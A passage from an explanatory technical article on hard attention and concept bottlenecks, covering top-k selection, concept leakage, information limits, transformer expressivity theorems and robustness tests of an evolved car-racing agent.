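# Hard attention and concept bottlenecks: effects on robustness, auditability and capability

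## What a hard bottleneck is and what is claimed for it

A bottleneck is a stage in a model that limits how much information about the input reaches later stages. A hard bottleneck passes on only a few discrete items, such as some patches of an image or a short list of yes-or-no answers. Engineers have put hard bottlenecks into game-playing agents, image classifiers and large language models. Some wanted to save computation. Others hoped the bottleneck would keep out irrelevant detail that could mislead the model, and would leave less for a person to check.

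Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, trained an agent with a hard bottleneck to drive a car round the track in CarRacing, a simple video game. At every step the agent shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and divides it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, taken every four pixels. A small scoring module ranks the patches and selects the top ten. The controller, a recurrent network of 16 units that steers and brakes, receives only the coordinates of those patches' centres, so each frame of 27,648 colour values is reduced to twenty numbers before it reaches the controller.

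### Soft attention and top-k selection

The ranking rests on attention, a way of scoring items for relevance that language models also use. The model multiplies each item by learned matrices to get short vectors called queries and keys. The query belongs to the position that is to receive information, and the key to an item that might supply it. Their dot product is the attention score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive weights that sum to one:

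$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Soft attention averages all the items' values using these weights, so every item has some influence on the output. Top-k selection keeps only the k items with the highest scores. In the version that *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) describes for language models, it then recomputes the softmax over those items. Suppose there are four items, the query is (1, 1) and k is 2.

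| Item | Key | Score | Value | Soft weight | Top-2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0 | 30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1 | 100 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Output | | | | 17.0 | 12.7 |

Let D be a distractor, meaning input that is irrelevant to the task and may change between training and use. If its value rises from 100 to 1,000, the soft output climbs from 17 to about 46, while the top-2 output stays at 12.7. This illustrates the argument for robustness, but hard attention protects only against inputs that the selector (the component that does the scoring) rejects. The model computes D's key from D itself, so a change in D can also change its score. At a score of 1.5, D would push B out of the top two and, even with its old value of 100, raise the output to 44.

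The driving agent uses the same components a little differently. Each patch has both a query and a key, so the module computes a 529 by 529 table of weights and adds up each column. Tang and colleagues compare this to an election in which every patch divides one vote among all the patches. The module passes on the ten patches with the most votes, without computing a weighted average.

Hard attention can also choose its input at random. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) presents two versions of an image-captioning model that use the same softmax weights. The hard version samples one image location, using the weights as probabilities. The soft version takes the weighted average of all the locations, which equals the expected value of the hard version's input.

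### Patches, concepts and tokens

Three families of model use hard bottlenecks, and each restricts something different. Patch selection in agents restricts the field of view, and an inspector can see the chosen patches highlighted on the game screen in each frame.

A concept bottleneck model instead restricts the vocabulary that the prediction can use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes such a model as $f(g(x))$, where a network $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of concepts that people have named in advance, and a second network $f$ predicts the answer from that list alone. In one of the paper's two applications, $g$ reads a knee x-ray and estimates ten clinical features, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and $f$ turns these estimates into a grade of arthritis. The inspector can read the list of estimates and edit it. If she thinks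 that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image, she can correct that entry and have $f$ recompute the grade. This is called a concept intervention, and it is the main thing a concept model offers that a heat map does not. It shows how the model's grade depends on its own entry for bone spurs, not how bone spurs affect knees.

A hard concept model passes yes-or-no values to $f$, while a soft one passes probabilities, raw scores or longer vectors. Soft models are usually easier to train but awkward to intervene on. For example, Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 112 attributes such as wing colour, and two of its three versions pass raw scores to $f$. No raw score naturally corresponds to "yes" or "no", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of that attribute's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

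Sparse attention in language models narrows the list of earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) from which each new token can draw. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, a component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here $j$ runs over a small number of indexer heads, each with its own query and its own weight $w$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then runs over the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about one in sixty in a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek did this to reduce computation, which for the main attention now grows with the length of the text times 2,048 instead of with the square of the length. Any benefit to an inspector is a by-product, and the record to inspect is rather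 large, because the model makes a new selection for each token and, as *IndexCache* (2026) describes, at every layer. The lists of selected tokens are also less informative than they seem. By the middle layers, the vector stored at one token already mixes in material from others, so a token missing from the list may have contributed through a token that is on it.

### The training problem

Neural networks normally learn by back-propagation, which computes how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly and then moves the parameters accordingly. Top-k selection interferes with this because a slight change in an unselected item's score usually leaves the output unchanged. In the table above, raising C's score from 0 to 0.9 leaves the top-2 output at 12.7. Just past 1, C replaces B and the output jumps to 15.4. Before the jump the gradient for C's score is zero, so it gives no indication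 that including C might help, and at the jump there is no gradient at all. The problem is worse for the driving agent, whose controller receives only coordinates, so even the scores of the ten chosen patches do not enter the output.

Tang and colleagues therefore used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that doesn't need gradients. It draws a population of parameter settings from a bell-shaped distribution, tries each one in the game, and shifts the distribution towards the settings that scored best. They used 256 settings per generation and judged each in CarRacing by its mean score over 16 runs. CMA-ES tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, which becomes computationally demanding in large models, but their agent has only 3,667 parameters.

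An older solution is to choose at random and reinforce the choices that worked. Nicholas Butko and Javier Movellan used a method of this kind in a model of eye movements in 2008, though only some parts of their system learned. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, applied it to a neural network that learns as a whole, and the captioning model of Xu and colleagues directly extends that work. The 2014 network takes a series of glimpses of an image, and after each glimpse it draws the next location from a probability distribution that it has learned. A learning rule called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, adjusts that distribution:

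$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(u_t^i \mid s_{1:t}^i)\,(R_t^i - b_t)$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $M$ the number of trial runs, $\pi(u_t \mid s_{1:t})$ the probability of the choice made at step $t$ given what came before, $R_t$ the reward that followed, and $b_t$ a baseline, roughly the reward expected regardless of that choice. Choices followed by a reward above the baseline become more likely. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) gives this high variance as one reason such models are hard to train.

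Mnih and colleagues tested their network on 60-by-60-pixel images that contained a handwritten digit and scattered fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, it had an error rate of 5.2%, compared with 7.8% for a convolutional network of about the same size. They suggested that the network could ignore clutter by not looking at it. This slightly overstates how much the bottleneck excluded. Each glimpse held a sharp patch 12 pixels wide and two blurrier ones, 24 and 48 pixels wide, so much of the clutter still came through at low resolution.

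The straight-through estimator is cruder. The model makes its hard choice on the forward pass, and the backward pass ignores the threshold and sends the gradient through unchanged. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, calls the resulting estimate clearly biased. The gradient is only guaranteed to have the right sign when there is a single layer of such units.

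Large language models use a fourth method, in which the selector learns from a dense teacher. DeepSeek started from a finished model with ordinary attention, froze it, and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce the frozen model's attention weights, summed over all heads. Then it switched on top-k selection and trained everything for another 15,000 steps. In this second stage, the main model learned to predict text, while the indexer still learned only from the attention weights, now restricted to the selected tokens. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes the same two stages. This method matters for robustness because the indexer learns to predict which tokens the dense model would have attended to. If the dense model gives weight to a distractor, the indexer's training target does too.

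### What advocates claim

The boldest claim for hard bottlenecks is that they improve robustness. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote that their agent copes better with unseen changes to its game simply because it does not see details that could confuse it. Koh and colleagues gave a different reason for concept models. Many bird species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, and a network is less likely to identify it by the background. They added that they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to have this effect. The claim has less support for language models. *Look, Recite, Then Answer* (2025) credits DeepSeek's sparse attention with making the model more robust by filtering out distractors, but only in passing, in an analogy with its own system for diagnosing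 plant diseases. In its own report, DeepSeek justifies sparse attention by cost and benchmark scores.

The second claim is that narrow models are easier to audit, meaning that an outsider can learn what a decision depended on and predict how it would change. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that when only a few features are active at a time, it is easier to tell which of them drive an agent's decisions.

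The third claim is that a hard bottleneck reduces capability only a little. DeepSeek found no substantial drop in performance against the otherwise identical dense model, and Koh and colleagues called their concept models competitive with ordinary networks. But Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, consider a loss of accuracy inevitable in practice, because it is seldom feasible to list concepts that cover everything the task requires.

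### Leakage and bypass

The main worry about all three claims is that information gets past the bottleneck by a route the inspector does not see. This can happen in two ways, which require different remedies.

Leakage happens inside the channel, when a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's true value. Suppose a soft model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. An inspector would read both numbers as yes, but $f$ can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which the concepts had no bearing on the answer. A soft model still classified the data with high accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when the experimenters rounded the concept values to yes or no. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato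 and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

Papers disagree about whether rounding prevents leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that hard concept models cannot leak by definition, whereas *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain whatever form the concepts take. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hard model, since the 2025 paper also requires that the concepts be learned separately from the task. But discrete channels can carry information not described by their labels. When Tang and Ha retrained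 their driving agent with random noise in place of the grass, it got round the track, though not very well, with all its selected patches on the noise and none on the road. It seemed to steer by how many patches lay to the left and to the right. Inspecting the contents of those patches would have shown only noise, because the information was in which patches the agent selected.

A bypass is a connection that lets the final predictor use information from outside the named concepts or selected parts. Designers usually add one on purpose to compensate for an incomplete concept set, meaning one whose true values do not determine the answer. Koh and colleagues discussed this kind of side channel in 2020 and noted its drawback. It may carry its own evidence about bone spurs, so correcting the "bone spur" entry no longer corrects everything the model uses. Leakage causes the opposite problem, since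 overwriting a leaky entry also erases whatever else it carried. A bypass is easier for an auditor to find than leakage because it appears in the model's design, while a leaky concept looks like any other. The auditor can also cut off the bypass and see which answers change.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts bypasses as a form of leakage and argues that some leakage is necessary. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere else. The paper recommends keeping that information separate from the part of the representation that an intervention overwrites. One objection is that users can then no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its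 concept list is incomplete. This reply does not fully address an auditor's concern, because a leak-free model with a poor list will often be wrong, but its answer still depends only on the listed concepts.

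## How much can pass through a bottleneck, in theory

A hard bottleneck guarantees that two inputs with the same selected content produce the same output, and this can be shown without an experiment. The model can be written as $h(s(x))$, where the selector $s$ turns the input $x$ into the selected content and $h$ is everything that comes after it. If $s(x) = s(x')$, then $h(s(x)) = h(s(x'))$, however much the unselected pixels differ. This also holds for a controller with memory, like the driving agent's, as long as the selected content matches in every frame. Both runs start from the same internal state, and at each step the same state and selection produce the same action and next state. Soft attention and models with a bypass don't provide this guarantee.

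### A selector that reads the whole input

The guarantee applies only while the selection stays the same, and the selection depends on the whole input. In the earlier four-item example, a distractor changed the selection by outscoring item B. In the driving agent, a distractor can change the selection without being selected itself, because all 529 patches contribute to the ranking. Changing any patch alters both what it adds to the other patches' scores and what they add to its own. A blob in the corner of the screen that never reaches the top ten could still push the tenth-placed patch below the eleventh. An inspector watching the highlighted patches would see the new selection but not what caused it.

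For the same reason, the choice of items can convey information that the items do not contain. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) studied L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector picks the most important pixels of an image, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. When the selector could pick only one pixel of a handwritten digit, the pair still classified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel cannot show which digit it came from. The selector had classified the digit itself and signalled the answer to the predictor through the position of the pixel it chose.

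They also proved that this kind of training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the answer, there are no more classes than features, and the training objective penalises every selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input, whatever the task. A second result is that the selection can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, a heart scan might best predict the risk of death when the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest x-ray might be better when it is normal. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which of the two to pass on. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which one it receives, so the list of selected features omits troponin even though it mattered for every patient.

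Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, worked out exactly when a selection carries no hidden message: the probability of making it must depend only on the values of the features it includes. Their example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and the answer is their sum. Predicting it perfectly should take both features, but this selector manages with fewer:

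| First feature | Second feature | What the predictor receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, although it receives only 0.75 features on average. If it receives "first = 1", it can infer that the second feature is also 1, because otherwise the selector would have sent the second feature instead.

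Top-k selection generally violates the condition, because whether an item makes the top k depends on the scores of the rejected items, and those scores depend on the items' content. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a selector that chooses features in steps, using only the values of those it has already selected, and never drops one. The 2014 glimpse network of Mnih and colleagues has much the same structure, because it chooses each location based on its earlier glimpses. Such a selector also closes the gap in the robustness guarantee. A distractor in a location the model never selects cannot affect which locations it selects, so it cannot affect anything else. The drawback is that the model must choose each location before processing what is there.

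### Counting the bits

A channel with $M$ possible states can carry at most $\log_2 M$ bits. The driving agent's controller receives only the positions of ten patches out of 529, so the limit for each frame is

$$\log_2 \binom{529}{10} \approx 69 \text{ bits}.$$

If the positions arrive in order of rank, each set of ten has 3,628,800 possible orders, which adds almost 22 bits and brings the total to about 90. The 96 by 96 colour image holds 96 × 96 × 3 × 8 = 221,184 bits, so the bottleneck removes more than 99.9% of the capacity. But even without the order, 69 bits can distinguish about $4 \times 10^{20}$ situations, and with it, a controller with memory could receive up to 90,000 bits over an episode of 1,000 frames. These are upper limits, and a scoring module with about 1,200 parameters can't be optimised to use more than a small part of them. For a language model that selects 2,048 of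 128,000 earlier tokens, the same formula, ignoring order, gives about 15,000 bits for each new token at each layer.

A hard concept model with 112 yes-or-no attributes, the number in Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, passes at most 112 bits. Naming one of the 200 species in the data takes only $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. If training did not force the concepts to keep their meanings, eight of them could encode the species and the other 104 would be unnecessary.

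Training mostly holds the attributes to their meanings, but a few errors leave enough room for a code. Suppose we number fifteen of the attributes from 1 to 15, write the numbers of those marked "yes" in binary, and combine them with exclusive-or (adding binary digits without carrying). The result is one of 16 values, and the concept network can produce any of them by flipping at most one attribute. Two such groups give 16 × 16 = 256 codes, so the network could signal the species by getting at most two of its 112 attributes wrong, which would keep its concept accuracy at 98% or higher. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports concept accuracy of about 96% for actual hard models of these birds. Training is unlikely to find this particular scheme, but high concept accuracy evidently does not rule out a hidden code.

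Using real-valued concepts, stored as 32-bit numbers, instead of binary ones raises the limit for 112 concepts from 112 bits to 3,584. A single concept could then identify the species, because a probability given to three decimal places can take about 500 different values that all count as "yes".

### Sufficient and minimal representations

Capacity limits what could pass through a channel. To describe what a trained model actually passes, theorists use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$ on average. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the answer and $z$ a representation computed from $x$. In the definitions of *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), $z$ is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the answer, so that $I(z;y) = I(x;y)$. It is minimal if, among all sufficient representations,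 it has the smallest $I(x;z)$. The information bottleneck principle, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000, trades these aims off by minimising

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on predicting the answer.

Minimality matters for robustness because it limits how much a representation can contain about distractors. Call $n$ a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of the answer. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) gives a bound which, for a sufficient representation, reads

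$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

This is because the information $z$ contains about the answer and about an unrelated nuisance can't add up to more than the information it contains about the input. Suppose that a photograph determines which of 200 equally common species it shows, so that $I(x;y)$ is 7.6 bits. A sufficient representation of 112 bits could then hold up to 104 bits about the background, while one of 7.6 bits could hold none. Narrowness alone therefore guarantees that a bottleneck ignores distractors only when its size is very close to the minimum.

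Even a minimal representation gives less protection than it seems to, because the definition of a nuisance covers only content that is independent of the answer. If every duck in the training data is on water, the water is not a nuisance by this definition, so a minimal representation may rely on it and will then fail on a duck in a car park.

In these terms, the flaw in concept training is that it makes each component sufficient for its concept but not minimal. Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, since the input itself is trivially sufficient, as *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) notes in discussing how to test for probabilistic codes in the brain. Almudévar and colleagues state the missing condition as

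$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0,$$

which means that once the true value of concept $c_j$ is known, its component $z_j$ reveals nothing more about the input. Their remedy is to train an extra network to predict the component from the true concept, and to penalise the difference. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the component towards +3 for yes and −3 for no. If it succeeded completely, crows and blackbirds with black wings would get the same value apart from random noise.

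Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise all the information that the concept layer holds about the input. That total includes what the layer ought to hold, because

$$I(z_j;x) = I(z_j;c_j) + I(z_j;x \mid c_j),$$

so too strong a penalty would erase the concept along with the excess. At the strengths they used, compression did not generally reduce accuracy. A soft bird classifier trained jointly on concepts and species improved from 70.8% to 72.7% with one version of the penalty, though a hard classifier of animals fell from 83.6% to 82.3%.

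### Meaningless concepts that work

If real-valued concepts can carry so much information, a model might not need meaningful ones. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) tested this on a type of concept model that requires no human labelling. The model uses CLIP, a network that maps images and phrases to vectors in a shared space, here with 512 dimensions. The score for a concept such as "pointed ears" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, and a linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

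If a linear classifier can separate the classes using the image vectors, it can provably also separate them, with high probability, using the images' similarities to random vectors, once the number of random vectors is proportional to the dimension. With 512 random vectors, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the 512 scores are the original image vector in different coordinates. The linear layer can undo the change of coordinates and classify as if there were no bottleneck.

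Wang and Paschke replaced the concepts with random phrases from a dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 63% with eight random phrases, 90% with 64 and 92.6% with 512. A linear classifier with direct access to the image vectors reached 94.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was 72.8% with 1,000 random phrases, 72.9% and 73.1% for two models with meaningful concepts, and 73.0% with direct access. On these tasks, good accuracy is not evidence that a model's concepts mean what their labels suggest. Relevant concepts helped more on the 200 bird species, where accuracy was 52% with 400 random phrases and 65% with 400 relevant ones.

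Their own design arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts. Each branching point then needs its own large set of random vectors, so random concepts become useful more slowly. With 64 phrases, the tree scored 76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for the ordinary model. The tree also reached 90% with 512 phrases, so the problem still appears when there are enough phrases. The proof relies on real-valued scores and doesn't cover concepts rounded to yes or no.

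### What hard attention cannot compute

A bottleneck may also exclude information that the task requires. The most precise results concern transformers, the networks of stacked attention layers behind current language models. Theorists ask which formal languages, or sets of strings, a transformer can recognise. A standard test is parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. The answer depends on every bit, since flipping any one changes it.

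*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. The theorem assumes that each attention head selects only the position with the highest score, and that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as the input grows. The rest of the network can perform any calculation, with unlimited precision.

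For any such model and any fraction above zero, say 1%, Hahn's proof shows how to fix that fraction of the symbols in a long enough input so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining symbols. The fixed symbols get such high attention scores that the heads in each layer ignore almost everything else. Flipping an ignored bit changes the parity but not the output. Such models can still do some other tasks, such as checking that a string contains only 1s, which needs just one head that looks for a 0.

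Hahn's result also applies to distractors. For every model that meets Hahn's assumptions, there is a small set of symbols that would stop nearly all of a long input from affecting the output. This is a worst case, since someone would need to know the model to choose the symbols, and ordinary distractors may not have the same effect.

Later theorems compare transformers with circuits. The class $AC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, each taking any number of inputs. It does not include parity. $TC^0$ does, because it also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The table combines results from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, with an exact characterisation by Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly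 the Star-Free Languages*. The transformers in the table cannot write out intermediate steps.

| Attention | Assumptions | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One position per head | Every position can attend to every other; any rational precision | Some of $AC^0$, but not all |
| One position per head | Each position attends only to earlier ones; no information about position | Exactly the star-free languages |
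| Softmax, or an equal average of top-scoring ties | Fixed precision | Only languages in $AC^0$ |
| Softmax, or an equal average of top-scoring ties | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Only languages in $TC^0$ |

A language is star-free if it can be built from single letters using union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. The strings that repeat "ab" any number of times form a star-free language, but those that repeat "aa" do not, because recognising an even number of a's requires counting in twos. Yang and colleagues show that adding a suitable encoding of position extends the range of recognisable languages to all regular languages in $AC^0$. Repeated "aa" then becomes recognisable, since the position of the last letter gives the length, but parity remains unrecognisable.

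The third row of the table shows that soft attention alone does not remove the limit. With fixed precision, a softmax cannot spread its weight evenly over a long enough input, so it can't count either. With more precision, it can. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a soft-attention transformer that computes parity perfectly. But Yang and colleagues point out that transformers fail to learn parity in practice, which makes the hard-attention model in some ways more realistic.

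These theorems have little bearing on the sparse attention in current language models. DeepSeek's selector keeps 2,048 tokens instead of one, and the model then takes a softmax average over them. Each added layer multiplies the number of tokens the model can draw on, so two layers can in principle reach 2,048² tokens, or more than four million. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, notes that top-k models can compute parity by combining tokens in a tree once $k^L$ exceeds the length of the text, where $k$ is the number of tokens kept and $L$ is the number of layers. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reviews a proof that a fixed number of extra sparse layers can simulate one dense layer.

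Language models can also write out intermediate steps. To compute parity, for example, a model can write a running tally and update it one bit at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that even a model using attention to a single position can carry out any computation if it can write an unlimited number of intermediate tokens.

Ding's main theorem concerns a harder task, where the model must first work out where to look. Half of the input is a table of $N$ random bits. The other half encodes an address, with each digit given by the parity of a separate block of bits. The answer is the table entry at that address. Full attention can solve this in two layers, by computing the address in the first and looking up the entry in the second. A sparse model with $L$ layers does hardly better than guessing when $k$ lies between $N^{1/L}$ and $N^{1/(L-1)}$, even though information from every token could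 reach the output. The proof assumes that each token's vector holds few bits and that the selector scores tokens in pairs. Without the pairwise restriction, a selector could signal the value of any yes-or-no function through its choice of a single token, much as L2X did with pixels.

The paper's own constructions cast doubt on Ding's suggestion that this limit may help explain why open-weight models, most of which now use sparse attention, trail the best closed ones. For an input of 131,072 bits, a two-layer sparse model that selects 2,048 tokens can solve the task exactly if each token's vector holds 128 bits, the equivalent of eight 16-bit numbers. Real models have far larger vectors and many more layers. However, the construction allows arbitrary scoring and update functions, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn such a solution by ordinary training.

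## Evolved agents that act on a few image patches

The experiments on evolved agents centre on AttentionAgent, the driving agent described above. Tang and colleagues evolved it for two games, then tested how far its scores would fall if they changed the scenery without retraining it. Other researchers have since rerun it, estimated how often it fails badly, and replaced its patches with larger regions.

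### How the agent works and how it evolved

The selector turns the 147 colour values in each patch into a key $k$ and a query $q$ of only four numbers each, using one learned linear map for each. The total vote for patch $j$ is then

$$v_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{a_{im}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{k_i \cdot q_j}{\sqrt{147}}.$$

The selector receives no information about a patch's position, so two identical patches get identical votes anywhere on the screen. The controller receives only the positions of patches, not their contents. The two linear maps have 592 parameters each, and the controller, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), has the other 2,483.

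CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, adjusts the selector and the controller together. In the notation of Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, each generation begins by drawing $\lambda$ candidates around a current best guess $m$:

$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. After testing them, the algorithm moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones:

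$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda}$$

where $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the $i$-th best candidate, and better candidates get weights at least as large as those of worse ones. It then updates $C$ and $\sigma$. Suppose that a larger weight in the selector helps only when a certain weight in the controller grows with it. Candidates that increased both would rank high, so $C$ would stretch the cloud in that direction, and later generations would change the two together more often.

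$C$ has about 6.7 million distinct entries for this agent's 3,667 parameters and would have 11 trillion for 4.7 million parameters. The method also needs 4,096 runs of CarRacing in every generation.

### Scores in the original games

In CarRacing, the agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1,000/$n$ points for each of the track's $n$ tiles that it reaches. A run ends when the agent has reached every tile or after 1,000 steps, so an agent that finishes in $t$ steps scores 1,000 − 0.1$t$. By convention, an agent solves the game if it averages more than 900 points over 100 runs, which requires it to cover almost the whole track almost every time.

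In the second game, DoomTakeCover, monsters along the far wall of a room shoot fireballs. The agent can move left, move right or stand still, and gets one point for each step it survives, up to 2,100. The threshold is an average score of 750. Tang and colleagues used the same architecture for both games but evolved a separate agent for each.

| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
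| Patch agent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |
| World model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | – |
| Genetic algorithm that protects diversity | 4,733,485 | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | – |

The world model, by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, learns to compress each frame so that it can reconstruct the image, and a small controller acts on the compressed version. Risi and Stanley, in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019), instead used a genetic algorithm to evolve all parts of a similar network together. PPO is a standard method of reinforcement learning by gradient descent. Tang and colleagues had trouble finding a good version of it for CarRacing, and settled on the better of two solutions that hobbyists and researchers had posted online.

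The figures after ± are standard deviations over 100 test runs. In DoomTakeCover they are so large that the patch agent's lead of 33 points over the world model could easily be chance. The scores do support the conclusion that a very small agent with a severe bottleneck can match much larger ones on these two games. The paper's abstract describes the agent as at least 1,000 times smaller, which is right for the world model, but PPO's network is only about 120 times as large as the agent's.

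A hundred runs are too few to reveal rare failures. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared the patch agent with the world model on 2 million randomly generated tracks. Their average scores were almost the same, at 903 and 899, but the patch agent scored 150 or less on about 25 tracks per million, compared with 9.5 for the world model. Both tended to do badly where the track changed direction or radius abruptly. The patch agent had two distinct types of failure, and the world model had one. These tracks had no distractors, so the comparison can't show whether the bottleneck protects against them. It also can't show that the bottleneck caused the extra failures, since the two agents differ in nearly everything else.

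### Tests with altered scenery

Tang and colleagues tested one trained agent of each kind for 100 runs on each of three modified versions of CarRacing. The first version shifted the colours of the road and the grass at the start of each run, each by a random amount of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second covered 15% of the screen's width with black bars at the sides. The third added a red blob at a fixed position ahead and to the right of the car, where it would hide little of the road.

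| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch agent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The patch agent kept at least 95% of its score in every test. Two networks without a hard bottleneck did equally well with the blob, the plainest of the three distractors. PPO kept 99% of its score and the genetic algorithm kept 97%, against 98% for the patch agent. Tang and colleagues write that the baselines fail, which is too strong for the blob test.

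The patch agent's clearest advantage is in the colour test. Excluding distractors doesn't easily explain this, because changing the road's colour alters the patches that the agent needs. The guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply, since new colours could have changed all the votes. The agent did well because its ranking happened to hold up under the new colours.

In DoomTakeCover, the changes were higher walls, a different floor texture, and a blue sign with text that hovered near the top of the screen.

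| Agent | Original | Higher walls | New floor | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch agent | 1,125 ± 589 | 934 ± 560 | 1,120 ± 613 | 1,035 ± 627 |
| World model | 959 ± 564 | 243 ± 104 | 218 ± 69 | 240 ± 63 |

In these three tests, the world model lost about three-quarters of its score each time, while the patch agent lost 17% with higher walls and little or nothing in the other two. But the world model was the only baseline, and it is an easy one to beat on this kind of test. Its vision network was trained to reconstruct whole frames, so it has to encode the floor and walls whether or not they matter to the game. Tang and colleagues give this as the likely reason for its drop in score.

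### The fake lane, the cat and the noise

The agent failed under larger changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one, in a somewhat different colour, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane. It could not tell which of the two similar lanes mattered, and a narrower field of view does not help with that. The selector scores patches by their appearance, so a convincing copy of the road gets votes just as the real road does.

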